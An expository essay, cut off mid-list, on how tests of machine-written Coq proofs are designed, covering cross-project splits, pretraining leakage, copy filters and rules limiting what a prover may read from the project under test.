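# Cross-project splits, Coq versions and pretraining leakage in tests of machine-written Coq proofs

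## Public Coq projects as tests, and four meanings of "unseen"

Coq is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and theorems in a formal language and have their proofs checked mechanically. Mathematicians use it to check long proofs, and engineers use it to prove that a program meets its specification. Its developers finished renaming it Rocq with version 9.0 in March 2025, according to the release page of Rocq Prover (2025), but much of the research literature still uses the old name, including in the names of its test sets.

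Coq proofs are slow to write. Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues note in *Rango* (2024) that the verification code for CompCert, a C compiler with a Coq proof of correctness, is eight times as large as the compiler code. Researchers have therefore built provers, which are programs that write Coq proofs automatically, and they test them on finished, published projects. They remove the human proof of a theorem, have the prover write a new one, and check it with Coq. The success rate is the share of test theorems for which the prover finds a proof that Coq accepts within a fixed limit on time or attempts.

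These rates have risen steeply. Yang and Deng (2019), in *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, reported 12.2% for their prover, ASTactic. Thompson and colleagues reported 32.0% for their prover, Rango, on a different set of projects, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, reported proofs of 91 of 100 theorems sampled from that second set. Whether this last result would hold on any new verification project depends on what went into the prover and its language model before the test.

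### Theorems, tactics and proof states

A Coq project is a set of files, normally in one repository, that build on one another. The files contain definitions, theorem statements, and proofs. (A lemma is a theorem proved mainly for use in other proofs.) A file can import other files and use their contents, so most proofs can use many earlier definitions and theorems. Yang and Deng counted an average of 13,340 available premises per theorem in CompCert.

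Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```
Theorem add_zero : forall n, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n.
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IHn. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

The commands between `Proof` and `Qed` are tactics, and the whole sequence is the proof script. At every point Coq displays a proof state, which consists of the goals still to be proved and the hypotheses available for each. The manual's chapter on Coq's *proof mode* gives the full definitions. In the example, the proof state starts with a single goal, the theorem itself. `induction n` replaces it with two. The first is `0 + 0 = 0`, which `reflexivity` closes by computation. The second is `S n + 0 = S n`, where `S n` is Coq's way of writing n + 1, with the hypothesis `IHn` that n + 0 = n. Simplifying and then rewriting with that hypothesis makes the two sides identical. When a tactic does not fit the goal, Coq reports an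 error, and the person or prover has to try something else.

Coq certifies the proof term that a script builds, rather than the script itself. A theorem's statement is a type and its proof is a term of that type, roughly as 3 is a term of the type of natural numbers. Tactics build the proof term piece by piece, and `Qed` then passes it to the kernel, a type checker that confirms that the term has the type the theorem states. According to the Rocq Prover manual, users need to trust only the kernel, so a faulty tactic does no harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Likewise, *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a language model uses a lemma that does not exist, Coq rejects the script and the attempt fails.

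Provers that can edit files need further checks, because a project can compile without containing the requested proof. For example, the command `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and declares the goal an axiom, and Coq reports no error. Zhou and colleagues accept a machine-written proof only if Coq accepts the repository, the theorem's statement has not changed, the target file contains no proof-skipping commands, and the repository has no new axioms.

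### CompCert, CoqGym and CoqStoq

CompCert is a realistic optimizing compiler for C, and its Coq development proves that compilation preserves the meaning of the source program. It is an attractive test because it is real software rather than a textbook exercise. It has also been public for a long time.

CoqGym, which Yang and Deng published in 2019, contains 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 projects, including CompCert. It also records the proof states inside each proof and lets a program send tactics to Coq and receive the new goals. Yang and Deng divided it by project.

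CoqStoq is larger, with 196,929 theorems from 2,226 repositories. Thompson and colleagues gathered it from GitHub repositories that listed Coq as their main language in November 2023. They set aside 12 projects, containing 10,396 theorems, as the benchmark. CompCert accounts for 6,091 of those theorems (59%), so an overall CoqStoq score mostly reflects performance on CompCert.

Both collections consist mostly of short proofs. Zhou and colleagues found that about 92% of the test theorems have human proofs of at most thirty steps. RAIN solves nearly everything, but it succeeds less often on theorems with longer human proofs. In repeated runs, it succeeded in 95.7% of its attempts on theorems within the thirty-step range and in 51.8% on longer ones. The second figure is rough because the sample included only 11 of the longer theorems.

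### Kinds of prover

For the question of what a prover has seen, the useful way to sort provers is by where their knowledge of Coq comes from.

Some provers are neural networks trained from scratch on Coq proofs. ASTactic was trained on CoqGym's training projects to generate tactics as syntax trees, and a depth-first search combines the tactics into proofs. Proverbot9001, which uses recurrent networks, and Graph2Tac, which uses graph networks, were also trained from scratch. Everything such a model has learned about Coq comes from proofs its developers chose, so an accurate list of the training files is enough to establish what it has seen.

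Other provers rely on search. Tactician keeps a database of proof states and the tactics that people applied to them. It looks up the stored states most similar to a new one and tries their tactics. CoqHammer selects lemmas that look relevant, translates the goal for external automatic solvers, and rebuilds a Coq proof if a solver succeeds. The approaches work well together; adding external solvers raised ASTactic's success rate from 12.2% to 30.0%.

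Rango belongs to a newer family that starts from a pretrained language model, one already trained on a very large general corpus. It uses DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for program code, fine-tuned (trained further) on CoqStoq's training projects. At each step, Rango also looks up similar proofs and relevant lemmas in the project under test and adds them to the model's input. It samples a tactic, runs it in Coq, and restarts the proof after an error, for up to ten minutes per theorem.

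A system can also skip fine-tuning and just prompt a pretrained model. PALM, for example, gives a general-purpose model selected lemmas, asks it for a complete proof script, and repairs common errors with fixed rules, using CoqHammer as a fallback.

Agents let the model decide when to look things up and when to backtrack, whereas in Rango and PALM a surrounding program decides. ProofCoder, as Afonso and colleagues describe it, is one such agent. RAIN's model likewise searches the repository, edits the proof and runs Coq. General coding agents can do the same without being designed for proofs. With GPT-5.4 and ten tries per theorem, OpenAI's Codex solved 96% of Zhou and colleagues' CoqStoq sample and RAIN solved 95%. People already use such agents on new verification work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many copies of Anthropic's Claude Code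 working in parallel on a proof of the xv6 operating system kernel, each editing Coq files and running the project's build to check them.

### A valid proof can be a recalled proof

The kernel checks only the proof term, so it accepts a proof that a model reproduced from its training data just as it accepts one that the model worked out. Either proof is enough for someone who needs the theorem, since both are equally valid. But the difference is crucial for estimating how a prover will do on next year's project, because that project's proofs will not be in the prover's training data.

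An example from CompCert that Thompson and colleagues use to present Rango shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. It concerns how a compiler rearranges memory. *A Verified CompCert Front-End for an Enhanced Memory Model* explains that each local variable in a C program has its own block of memory, but later in compilation a function's variables sit at different offsets inside one block, the stack frame. CompCert describes such a rearrangement with a memory injection, a function f that maps each block either to nothing or to another block and an offset within it.

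The notation $v_1 \sim_f v_2$ means that f relates the value $v_1$ before the rearrangement to the value $v_2$ after it. In CompCert's *Module Values*, the file `Values.v`, ordinary numbers must stay the same, pointers shift according to f, and an undefined value may turn into anything. The file's lemma `val_inject_compose` shows that two rearrangements in a row behave like one. If $v_1 \sim_f v_2$ and $v_2 \sim_g v_3$, then $v_1 \sim_h v_3$, where h applies f and then g and adds the offsets.

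A second file, `Memdata.v`, deals with what a single memory cell can hold: a concrete byte, an undefined content, or a byte-sized fragment of some larger value. The lemma `memval_inject_compose` makes the same claim about these contents. For bytes and undefined contents the proof is immediate. For fragments, the definition of the relation refers back to the values that the fragments come from, and the remaining goal is exactly what `val_inject_compose` provides. Rango found this proof:

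```
intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor. auto.
eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
```

Rango retrieved the human proof of `val_inject_compose` before its first step. That proof begins much like Rango's, by taking apart the first assumption and then the second. Rango later retrieved the proof of `memval_inject_incr`, an earlier lemma in `Memdata.v` whose proof ends with `eapply val_inject_incr; eauto`. Rango's last line is the same except for the lemma name. The retrieved proofs are therefore enough to explain Rango's proof.

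However, the human proof of `memval_inject_compose` in CompCert's *Module Memdata* also contains the line `eapply val_inject_compose; eauto`, although it treats the cases one after another and Rango handles them together. A model pretrained on CompCert could have produced the line from memory. Thompson and colleagues attribute Rango's success to retrieval, and note that Tactician and Proverbot9001 fail on this theorem. But those two provers also lack a pretrained language model, so their failure is consistent with either retrieval or memory. A line this short may also just be what any competent Coq user would write.

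### Four meanings of "unseen"

If a paper calls `memval_inject_compose` an unseen theorem, the weakest meaning is that the theorem and its proof were absent from the prover's training set. The rest of `Memdata.v` may still have been in that set, including `memval_inject_incr`, whose proof is nearly a template for the hard case.

A stricter test withholds all of `Memdata.v`, so the file is new but belongs to a project already used in training. This removes the template but leaves `Values.v` available for training, so the prover may have learned from `val_inject_compose` and its proof, and from CompCert's naming conventions and common tactics.

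The tester can also withhold every file of CompCert from the prover's own training, though the project may still have appeared in pretraining. Rango meets this standard because Thompson and colleagues kept the benchmark projects out of fine-tuning. They could not keep them out of DeepSeek-Coder's pretraining, which had taken place before they began. That pretraining corpus is not public, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that it may include the benchmark projects, all of which predate the model's training cutoff.

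A prompted model or an off-the-shelf coding agent automatically meets this third standard, "no test project in the training data", because its builders did no training of their own on Coq proofs. Meeting it is therefore no evidence that the underlying model didn't see the project in pretraining. For a network trained from scratch, such as ASTactic, the same claim is strong evidence that the project is unseen, because there was no pretraining.

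The strictest meaning of "unseen" is that the project was also absent from the model's pretraining data. Nobody can establish this for CompCert with a recent language model, so researchers turn to younger projects. Zhou and colleagues used Parcas, a Coq development that first appeared online on May 29, 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model they were testing. They add that the model may still have learned general proof patterns. This is true but seems a lesser worry, because a human expert also brings general patterns to a new project.

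All four meanings of "unseen" concern what came before the test. They don't specify what a prover may be given as input during it. For example, Rango's input included finished proofs from CompCert itself while it worked on CompCert's `memval_inject_compose`.

They also have to apply to the text of the proofs, not the names of repositories. CertiKOS, a separate project that verifies an operating system kernel, publishes a version of the same CompCert file as *Library compcert.common.Memdata*. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) mentions that VST, a toolset for proving C programs correct, comes with a copy of CompCert's front end. A tester who removes the CompCert repository from a training set but leaves in projects like these may believe that all of CompCert is new to the prover when even the theorem being tested was in the training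 set.

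## Splits by theorem, by file and by project

To train and test a prover on one body of Coq proofs, its developers first divide the theorems into two sets. They can assign theorems one at a time, or keep whole files or whole projects together. For every training theorem t and every test theorem u, the three kinds of split guarantee the following:

| Split | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Theorem split | t ≠ u |
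| File split | file(t) ≠ file(u) |
| Project split | project(t) ≠ project(u) |

A project split also keeps every file and theorem from appearing in both the training and test sets, and a file split does the same for theorems. A project split is always cross-project, while a theorem or file split is within-project if any one project supplies both training and test theorems.

### What a model can learn about the test project

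Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, present their prover Proverbot9001 with this theorem from CompCert:

```
Theorem eval_mulhs:
 binary_constructor_sound mulhs Val.mulhs.
```

CompCert includes a theorem that the expression it builds for a certain kind of multiplication evaluates to the right value. The theorem is stated using `binary_constructor_sound`, a definition that takes a way of building expressions and a specification, so changing those two names gives the same claim about another operation. Under a theorem split, the training set can include such similar theorems from the same file, and a model may only have to change a name in one of their proofs.

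A file split removes the siblings but leaves much of the project in the training data, including the project's own tactics. While searching for a proof of `eval_mulhs`, Proverbot9001 tried `TrivialExists`, a tactic that CompCert defines for its own proofs. A model that had never trained on CompCert would be unlikely to propose it.

The model also learns the project's vocabulary. Proverbot9001 chooses a tactic using only the goal's leading symbol, the previous tactic, and the leading symbol of the hypothesis that seems most relevant. It recognizes only the 100 most common leading symbols. If all the training files come from CompCert, those symbols are CompCert's, and the model can learn which tactics usually work on goals that begin with each one.

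The other files also show how people in the project use its existing lemmas, and whether they prefer long explicit scripts or short ones that rely on automation. With a random file split, the training set can include files that import the test file. These files show what the test file's lemmas are for by applying them, but someone writing the test file for the first time could not have had these later files.

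A project split removes all of this except what the test project shares with other projects, so it is the right test for a prover that people will use on new projects without retraining. A file split suits a team that trains a prover on the finished part of its own project and then runs it on the rest. Such a team would do better to test on the most recent files than on a random selection.

### Training and testing on CompCert

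Sanchez-Stern and colleagues split CompCert by file, 90 to 10, and removed the test files that contained no proofs, which left 162 files for training and 13 for testing. Proverbot9001 proved 97 (19.4%) of the 501 test theorems without external solvers and 138 (28%) with CoqHammer. CoqHammer alone proved about 7%, so most of the combined result came from the learned model.

These are within-project results. To find out whether the training was useful elsewhere, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues ran the model trained on CompCert, without CoqHammer, on three other Coq projects:

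| Project | Subject | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| concat | category theory | 514 | 91 (17.7%) |
| float | floating-point numbers | 742 | 100 (13.5%) |
| zfc | set theory | 241 | 41 (17.0%) |

Across these projects, the prover proved 232 of 1,497 theorems, or 15.5%, compared with 19.4% on CompCert. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues conclude that training transfers effectively and that programmers could use the prover from the start of a new project. The results show that a model trained on a single compiler can prove some theorems about sets and categories.

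These results don't show how much the change of project lowered performance, because the test theorems changed too. If float's theorems are harder than CompCert's, a model trained on float might do no better on them. If they are easier, changing projects lowered performance by more than the results suggest. Separating the effect of the project change from the difference in difficulty would require a second model, trained on part of float and tested on the same float theorems.

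### Holding out whole projects

Yang and Deng built CoqGym for testing across projects. They assigned projects with 43,844 proofs to training, 13,875 to validation (the set that developers use to tune a model) and 13,137 to testing. ASTactic proved 12.2% of the test theorems on its own and 30.0% with external solvers.

CompCert is not one of CoqGym's 27 test projects, which Proverbot9001's developers list on their *test projects* page. It must therefore be in CoqGym's training or validation set. Which one makes little difference for the published provers, since they trained on both. Yang and Deng's *CoqGym* code release (2019) contains 121,644 training steps and 68,180 validation steps, which add up to about the 190,000 steps they report using to train ASTactic. *Passport* (2022), which studies how provers can use the names in Coq code, reports 57,719 training theorems, exactly the sum of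 CoqGym's training and validation proofs.

No CompCert theorem counts towards the CoqGym scores in *Passport* and *QEDCartographer* (2024), a paper on a prover that uses reinforcement learning. A reader could easily miss this, because both papers name CompCert among CoqGym's projects.

The placement also affects a comparison in the Proverbot9001 paper. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues ran ASTactic on their 13 CompCert test files, once trained on CoqGym's original training set and once on their own 162 files, and reported the better result. The original training set probably contained the test theorems and their proofs. Yet even with CoqHammer, ASTactic proved only 48 of the 501 theorems in the better run. Evidently, a small network that generates one tactic at a time can train on a proof and still fail to find it again.

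The same prover can have scores from different splits. Proverbot9001's own page *Comparison to other projects* also gives results for a version trained on CoqGym's training projects and run on its test projects. *QEDCartographer* uses both designs. Its main evaluation is on CoqGym's test projects, while its ablation studies, which remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, use the 13 CompCert files. Those studies measure contributions on a familiar project, and a part could matter more or less on an unfamiliar one.

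CoqGym's split is still in use. *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* (2026) tests provers on the same 27 projects and 13,137 theorems.

Graph2Tac also holds out whole projects, in the form of Coq packages, and requires that no training package depend on a test package. Otherwise, a training package could import a test package and apply its lemmas, and the model would learn their names and typical uses. A test package can still import a training package, much as a new project imports existing libraries.

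CoqStoq is the only large collection here that holds out CompCert. Thompson and colleagues collected its repositories as they stood on November 5, 2023, without requiring a minimum number of stars or contributors, and kept files that compiled under Coq 8.18. The benchmark consists of CompCert, four projects from Coq-community (a volunteer group that maintains Coq projects), and seven projects from CoqGym's test list. Another 6 repositories, with 4,971 theorems, form the validation set, and the remaining 2,208 repositories, with 181,562 theorems, form the training set. Most of the training projects are smaller than the benchmark projects, so the benchmark also tests whether a model works on larger projects than those it mostly trained on.

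CompCert therefore has a different status in each design:

| Design | What the developers hold out | CompCert's place |
|---|---|---|
| Proverbot9001's original test | 13 CompCert files | training and test |
| CoqGym | 27 projects | training or validation |
| Graph2Tac | whole packages | training |
| CoqStoq | 12 repositories | test |

Provers trained on different projects are hard to compare directly. Thompson and colleagues wanted to compare Rango with Graph2Tac, but Graph2Tac had trained on 9 of the 12 benchmark projects. They excluded those projects, along with theorems whose statements differed between the Coq versions that the two provers need, which left 496 theorems, less than 5% of the benchmark. Rango proved 276 and Graph2Tac 265. Graph2Tac did better on PolTac, a library of tactics for inequalities, with 138 proofs to Rango's 127, but Rango did better on the other two projects.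 A lead of 11 theorems across three projects is too small to rank the provers.

### Copies that pass an exact-match filter

CoqStoq splits by repository, so a copy of CompCert inside somebody else's repository counts as part of a different project. To guard against this, Thompson and colleagues remove a training file if any theorem statement in it exactly matches a statement in the validation set or the benchmark.

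The filter catches plain copies, but small edits can defeat it. Take `memval_inject_compose`, the CompCert lemma from Rango's example, whose statement calls the three memory contents `v1`, `v2` and `v3`. Suppose a fork (a repository cloned from another) calls them `a`, `b` and `c`:

```
Lemma memval_inject_compose:
 forall f g a b c,
 memval_inject f a b -> memval_inject g b c ->
 memval_inject (compose_meminj f g) a c.
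```

The two lemmas differ as text, but they state the same proposition in Coq because the names of variables bound by `forall` do not affect meaning. The same proof can work for both, because Rango's script never mentions `v1` or `a` and refers to the two assumptions as `H` and `H0`, names that Coq assigns automatically. A model trained on the fork's lemma and proof would have the complete answer to the test theorem.

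A filter could handle renaming by comparing Coq's internal form of the statements, where the names of bound variables don't matter. A changed hypothesis is harder to catch. If the fork's author adds the assumption `v1 <> Undef` before the conclusion, the lemma no longer covers undefined memory contents, which makes it a different and weaker theorem. The same script should still prove it, because it doesn't need the extra assumption. To find this copy, a filter would have to measure how similar the two statements are, or compare the proofs as well.

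The filter is stricter than these examples suggest, because one exact match removes the whole file. If a fork changes only `memval_inject_compose` in `Memdata.v`, the filter still removes the fork's copy of that file because the other lemmas match. An edited lemma survives only if no other statement in its file matches. This can happen when somebody copies a few lemmas into their own file and adapts them, or when a fork adds a parameter to every statement in a file.

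Research on F*, a programming language whose programs carry machine-checked proofs, gives some idea of how much splitting by project reduces the number of copies in a test set. Microsoft (2024) published *FStarDataSet*, a data set of F* programs and proofs from eight open-source projects, with one test set from projects used in training and another from different projects. The study behind the data, *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, found 343 clones in the within-project test set and 7 in the cross-project one.

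Part of the difference is due to size. In the current release, the within-project file is about seven times as large as the cross-project file (162 megabytes against 22.8). If clones were equally common in both, the within-project set would have about 50, compared with 7 in the cross-project set. It has 343, which suggests that clones are roughly seven times as common within projects.

The low cross-project figure may not hold for CoqStoq. Eight selected projects offer few chances for one to contain a copy of another. CoqStoq has more than 2,200 repositories, and Thompson and colleagues included them regardless of who wrote them or why.

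### Shared libraries, shared authors and imports

Copies clearly defeat the purpose of a project split, but other connections between projects are harder to judge. A useful test is whether the training material could have existed before the test project began. If it could, there is no reason to exclude it, because a prover would also have such material when working on a new project.

Cross-project splits usually allow training and test projects to share libraries. The Coq standard library is one of CoqGym's projects but not a test project, so provers train on it and then use its lemmas in the test projects. A human author starting a new project also knows the standard library.

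Libraries can contribute tactics as well as lemmas. The sample record in CoqGym's documentation contains a human proof from the StructTact project. The proof uses `break_match`, a tactic that StructTact defines for splitting a goal into cases. StructTact is outside the test set, but Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems, imports it and is in the test set. A prover can therefore learn from StructTact when `break_match` is useful, then use it in Verdi. ASTactic could not do this, because Yang and Deng excluded user-defined tactics from the ones it can generate. If a prover without that restriction performs differently from ASTactic on Verdi, the shared library might explain part of the difference.

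Projects with a common author can also be on opposite sides of a project split. *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (2020) trains models to suggest lemma names, using projects that all depend on Mathematical Components (MathComp), a large library of formalized mathematics. It groups the projects by how close they are to MathComp. Projects in the group next to the core library follow MathComp's coding conventions and have a main contributor who also did significant work on the core. The study tests generalization on infotheo, a project left out of training that would have belonged to this group.

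A split with different projects from the same community in training and test is a correct project split by definition, and it usefully measures how well a model does on that community's next project. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would do for a team with other habits. Anyone who wants to judge that has to check who wrote the training and test projects, since a list of repository names doesn't include this information.

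The direction of imports between training and test projects matters. If the test project imports a training project, the training project is like any other library. If a training project imports the test project, it fails the "could have existed before" test, because nobody can apply a lemma before someone has stated it. Graph2Tac's dependency rule excludes this second case. CoqGym avoids one instance by putting Verdi and verdi-raft, which builds on Verdi, together in the test set.

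Thompson and colleagues describe no such rule for CoqStoq, and two of its benchmark projects, ExtLib and MathClasses, are libraries that other people import. Their filter wouldn't remove a file that imports one of them, since the file applies the library's lemmas without restating them. But the file had to compile, so it could enter the training set only if the library was installed or the repository included its own copy. This kind of leak is less serious than a leak through a fork because it reveals a lemma's name and use but not its proof.

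### The same theorems under a file split and a project split

Proverbot9001's transfer test changed the theorems along with the training data. Thompson and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with Rango. They split the files of CoqStoq at random, ignoring project boundaries, and trained a second version of Rango on the training part. They then ran both versions on 500 theorems that were in the test sets of both the file split and the original project split. They did the same with variants of Rango that could not look up lemmas in the project under test, could not look up finished proofs there, or could look up neither.

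| Version of Rango | Project split | File split | Increase in theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 160 (32.0%) | 184 (36.8%) | 15% |
| Without lemma retrieval | 159 (31.8%) | 177 (35.4%) | 11% |
| Without proof retrieval | 111 (22.2%) | 140 (28.0%) | 26% |
| Without any retrieval | 89 (17.8%) | 127 (25.4%) | 43% |

Within each row, the theorems and the method are the same, and the intended difference is whether the model trained on other files from the test projects. Every version did better with that training. The version without retrieval gained most, presumably because it had no other source of project-specific knowledge. Thompson and colleagues conclude that proof retrieval supplies much of what a model would otherwise have to learn from training on the project.

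The contrast looks sharper in the last column's percentages than in the counts, because the versions without retrieval start from fewer proofs. Out of 500 theorems, the complete version gained 24 and the version without any retrieval gained 38. Treating the two runs of the complete version as independent samples gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the difference, which is larger than the gain of 4.8 points. The real margin is probably narrower because both runs used the same theorems. For the version without any retrieval, the gain of 7.6 points is larger than its margin of about 5. The benefit of training on the project is therefore well supported for a model that can't look anything up, but it is less certain for the complete system, and the difference between the two gains is even less certain.

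Dividing files at random also changes the mix of training data. It adds files from large projects such as CompCert and removes files from the smaller projects that dominate CoqStoq's usual training set. Thompson and colleagues describe the exact-match filter only for the project split. If they did not apply it to the file split, some of the extra proofs could come from copies of test theorems in other repositories.

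Pretraining, however, may have narrowed the gap between the two splits. If Rango's language model was pretrained on the test projects, the scores in the project-split column already reflect some knowledge of those projects, and the experiment measures only what fine-tuning added. The gap might be wider for a network trained from scratch, such as Proverbot9001.

The table also shows that Rango proved 89 theorems when it neither trained on a project's other files nor retrieved from the project during the test. Training on those files raised the count to 127. Retrieval alone raised it to 160, with a model that had not been fine-tuned on any file from the test projects.

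## Reading the test project while proving

In-project retrieval means giving a prover lemmas or finished proofs from the test project while it works. This material is in the model's input only during the attempt and doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A project split controls only what the weights are trained on, so a prover can satisfy it and still be given the human proof of the lemma just above the one it is proving.

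A prover that was not trained on the test project may still read it while proving. How much this matters depends on what the prover reads and on what the score is supposed to predict.

### What three provers take from a project

Tactician reuses individual tactics. Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers (2020), in *Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant*, describe the steps. Tactician fills its database of tactics and proof states as Coq runs the human proofs. It reduces every state to a set of features: the identifiers in it and the pairs of adjacent identifiers. Given a new state, it computes the same kind of set and looks for the most similar stored ones. One of its similarity measures for two feature sets A and B is

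$$J(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{x\in A\cap B} w(x)}{\sum_{x\in A\cup B} w(x)}, \qquad w(x)=\log\frac{N}{n_x}$$

where N is the size of the database and n_x is the number of times feature x occurs in it. Sharing a rare identifier therefore counts for more than sharing an equals sign. Tactician then tries the tactics from the closest states, searching deepest below its best suggestion.

Tactician stores a tactic and its arguments as one unit, so it can repeat `rewrite add_zero` but can't swap in a different lemma. It can use a new lemma only after someone has used that lemma in a recorded proof. This may be why Tactician failed on `memval_inject_compose`, the CompCert lemma that Rango proved. Tactician could not have suggested the step that applies `val_inject_compose` unless an earlier proof had already applied that lemma.

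Rango passes whole proofs to a language model, which can adapt them. It chooses from a proof bank, which contains the proofs above the current theorem in its file and those in the project files that this file depends on. The relevance of a banked proof P to the current state s is

$$\mathit{relevance}(P)=\max_{s_i\in \mathit{states}(P)}\mathit{similarity}(s,s_i)$$

Rango measures the similarity of two proof states with BM25, a standard text-search score that here compares their identifiers and gives less weight to common ones. It ranks each proof by its highest-scoring state, so a proof whose states score 2, 9 and 4 ranks above one whose states all score 6, even though its average is lower. This makes sense because a useful passage can occur in the middle of a proof whose theorem looks quite different from the one being proved.

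Rango repeats the ranking at every step and includes as many of the top proofs as fit into 1,024 tokens (word fragments). It ranks lemmas separately and includes only their statements, using up to 512 tokens.

Graph2Tac learns from a new project's definitions and theorem statements, but not from its proofs. It represents each definition as a vector of 128 numbers. During training, it learns a table of these vectors and also learns to compute them from the structure of the definitions. In a new project, it computes vectors for the new definitions in dependency order, so each definition's vector can build on those of the definitions it mentions. It also computes vectors for theorems, using only their statements, because using a theorem doesn't require knowing its proof. Graph2Tac can then choose a new lemma as the argument of a tactic it already knows, but it can't learn new tactics from the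 project.

*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of information on 2,000 theorems from packages held out of training. Computing vectors for new definitions raised Graph2Tac's success rate from 17.4% to 26.1%. A version of Tactician's search that used the 1,000 most recent proof steps proved 25.8%, compared with 15.0% for a version limited to proofs from the training set. Combining the two methods gave 33.2%, so a project's statements and its proofs evidently help with different theorems.

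### How much Rango gains

Thompson and colleagues measured how much each kind of retrieval contributed by training separate versions of Rango without it. They tested these versions on 500 randomly chosen theorems from the CoqStoq benchmark, a different sample from the one in their file-split experiment.

| Version of Rango | Theorems proved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 150 (30.0%) |
| Without lemma retrieval | 145 (29.0%) |
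| Without proof retrieval | 102 (20.4%) |
| Without either | 93 (18.6%) |

Almost all of the gain comes from retrieving finished proofs. Adding them to a version that already retrieves lemmas raises the count by 48, while adding lemmas to a version that already retrieves proofs raises it by 5. Part of the reason must be that the two overlap, because a retrieved proof mentions the lemmas it uses and usually shows how to apply them.

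A variant that retrieved proofs only once, at the start, proved 111 theorems, 9 more than the version with no proof retrieval. The states that arise later in a proof seem to be much better search queries than the theorem itself.

The ranking makes only a small difference. Thompson and colleagues also built a variant of Rango that retrieves only the lines directly above the theorem. It proved 31.3% of the full benchmark, compared with 32.0% for the normal Rango. Neighboring lemmas tend to have similar proofs, so the nearest text is often the most useful. Alternating between the two methods proved 33.5%, which suggests that each proves some theorems the other misses. For example, Rango proved one theorem in CompCert's `Values.v` using the lemma `Int.swap_cmpu`, which comes from another file and had not been used earlier in `Values.v`.

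The result for the preceding lines also affects how to classify other provers. A system with no retrieval component can still get most of this benefit if its prompt includes the file up to the target theorem.

### The first lemma and the last

The case for allowing this access is that a proof engineer adding a lemma to a project can also read everything already there, and usually does. The test reproduces that situation if the prover is given only the proofs that come before the target. Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers designed their evaluation this way to simulate a user developing Coq's standard library one lemma at a time.

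The objection to letting a prover read the test project is that the score then measures how well the prover adapts to a partly finished project, and doesn't show whether it could help start one.

The objection is clearly right for the first lemma of a new project. Rango fills its proof bank and lemma bank only from the project under test, so both are empty, and the model has only the theorem, the proof state and its weights. Tactician has a slight advantage because it can use tactics from the libraries the file imports. Blaauwbroek and colleagues found that Graph2Tac and the online version of Tactician's search did significantly better than the offline versions on theorems with at least 10 new dependencies, counting indirect ones, but a first lemma will often have fewer.

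The closest published figure for Rango at the start of a project is the 18.6% of 500 theorems it proved without retrieval. Its success rate on first lemmas may differ, because those theorems came from all stages of their projects and first lemmas are often easy.

The case for access is much stronger for the last lemma of a mature project. The bank may hold thousands of proofs, and the people who would run Rango there have them, so withholding them would test a situation that never comes up. A success is good evidence that the prover can help this team extend its project.

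In the Tactician evaluation, the test program restores the human proof after every attempt and adds its tactics to the database, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The prover can therefore learn from the human proofs of all earlier theorems. A prover working alone would have only its own proofs to learn from, and none for the theorems it had failed to prove. Proving a theorem in this test is not evidence that the prover could have brought the project to that point by itself.

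The order of a finished file can also make a theorem easier for a prover than it was for the person who wrote the proof. Thompson and colleagues note that people sometimes prove a series of lemmas solely to reach one main theorem. Those lemmas appear above the theorem, even if the person thought of them only after getting stuck on it, so a prover that reads the file doesn't have to work out which lemmas to state.

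A benchmark score averages over all these positions, but Thompson and colleagues break down their results by how many other files the theorem's file depends on. Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001 all do worse when that number is a hundred or more. Having a lot of earlier material evidently doesn't make late theorems easy, presumably because the theorems themselves get harder. Measuring how much retrieval helps at each stage would require repeating the ablation separately for early and late theorems.

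To test how well a prover could start a new project, testers would run it through the whole development in order and let it read only proofs it had found itself. AutoRocq, the agent in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), has part of what this test needs, since it stores data from its proofs so that it can reuse successful patterns on later lemmas. This storage also makes the order of the test theorems important. If testers present them in random order, the agent can use what it learned from a theorem late in the development to prove an earlier one.

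### The order rule

To keep in-project retrieval fair, a prover working on theorem t in file F may read the part of F above t and the files that F imports, directly or through other files. It may not read the human proof of t, anything below t in F, or any other file in the project. Blaauwbroek and colleagues state essentially this rule for Tactician, and Rango's proof bank follows it.

Evaluations of CoqHammer and similar tools, known as hammers, often use a looser version. Testers order all the files so that each comes after the files it imports, then let the prover learn from everything before F, including files that F doesn't import. This gives the prover more to learn from, but Blaauwbroek and colleagues consider it less faithful to a user's situation.

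The boundary has to come before the first step of t's own proof. When Tactician could also learn from the human's earlier steps in the same proof, its top suggestion matched the next human tactic 23.4% of the time, compared with 17.7% without those steps. Learning from them helps a user who is halfway through a proof, but a test of writing complete proofs must exclude them.

Coq enforces only part of the order rule. It stops a proof from applying a lemma that appears later in the file, but it can't stop a prover from reading that lemma's proof and copying its tactics. If `memval_inject_incr` came after `memval_inject_compose` in CompCert, Rango couldn't apply it, but the last line of its proof would be just as useful as a template.

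### What an agent can open

A surrounding program selects everything that Rango's model reads, so the program can enforce the rule. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, do the same with their ReCent-Prover. They build a database from all the theorems in CoqStoq, including descriptions of proof strategies that a language model wrote after reading the finished proofs. During a test, they restrict retrieval to lemmas available at the current location, explicitly to avoid data leakage. The restriction has to work perfectly because the database also covers the test theorems' own proofs.

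An agent that opens files for itself has more ways around the rule:

- **Later files.** The agent can read proofs further down the target file, or in files that import it.
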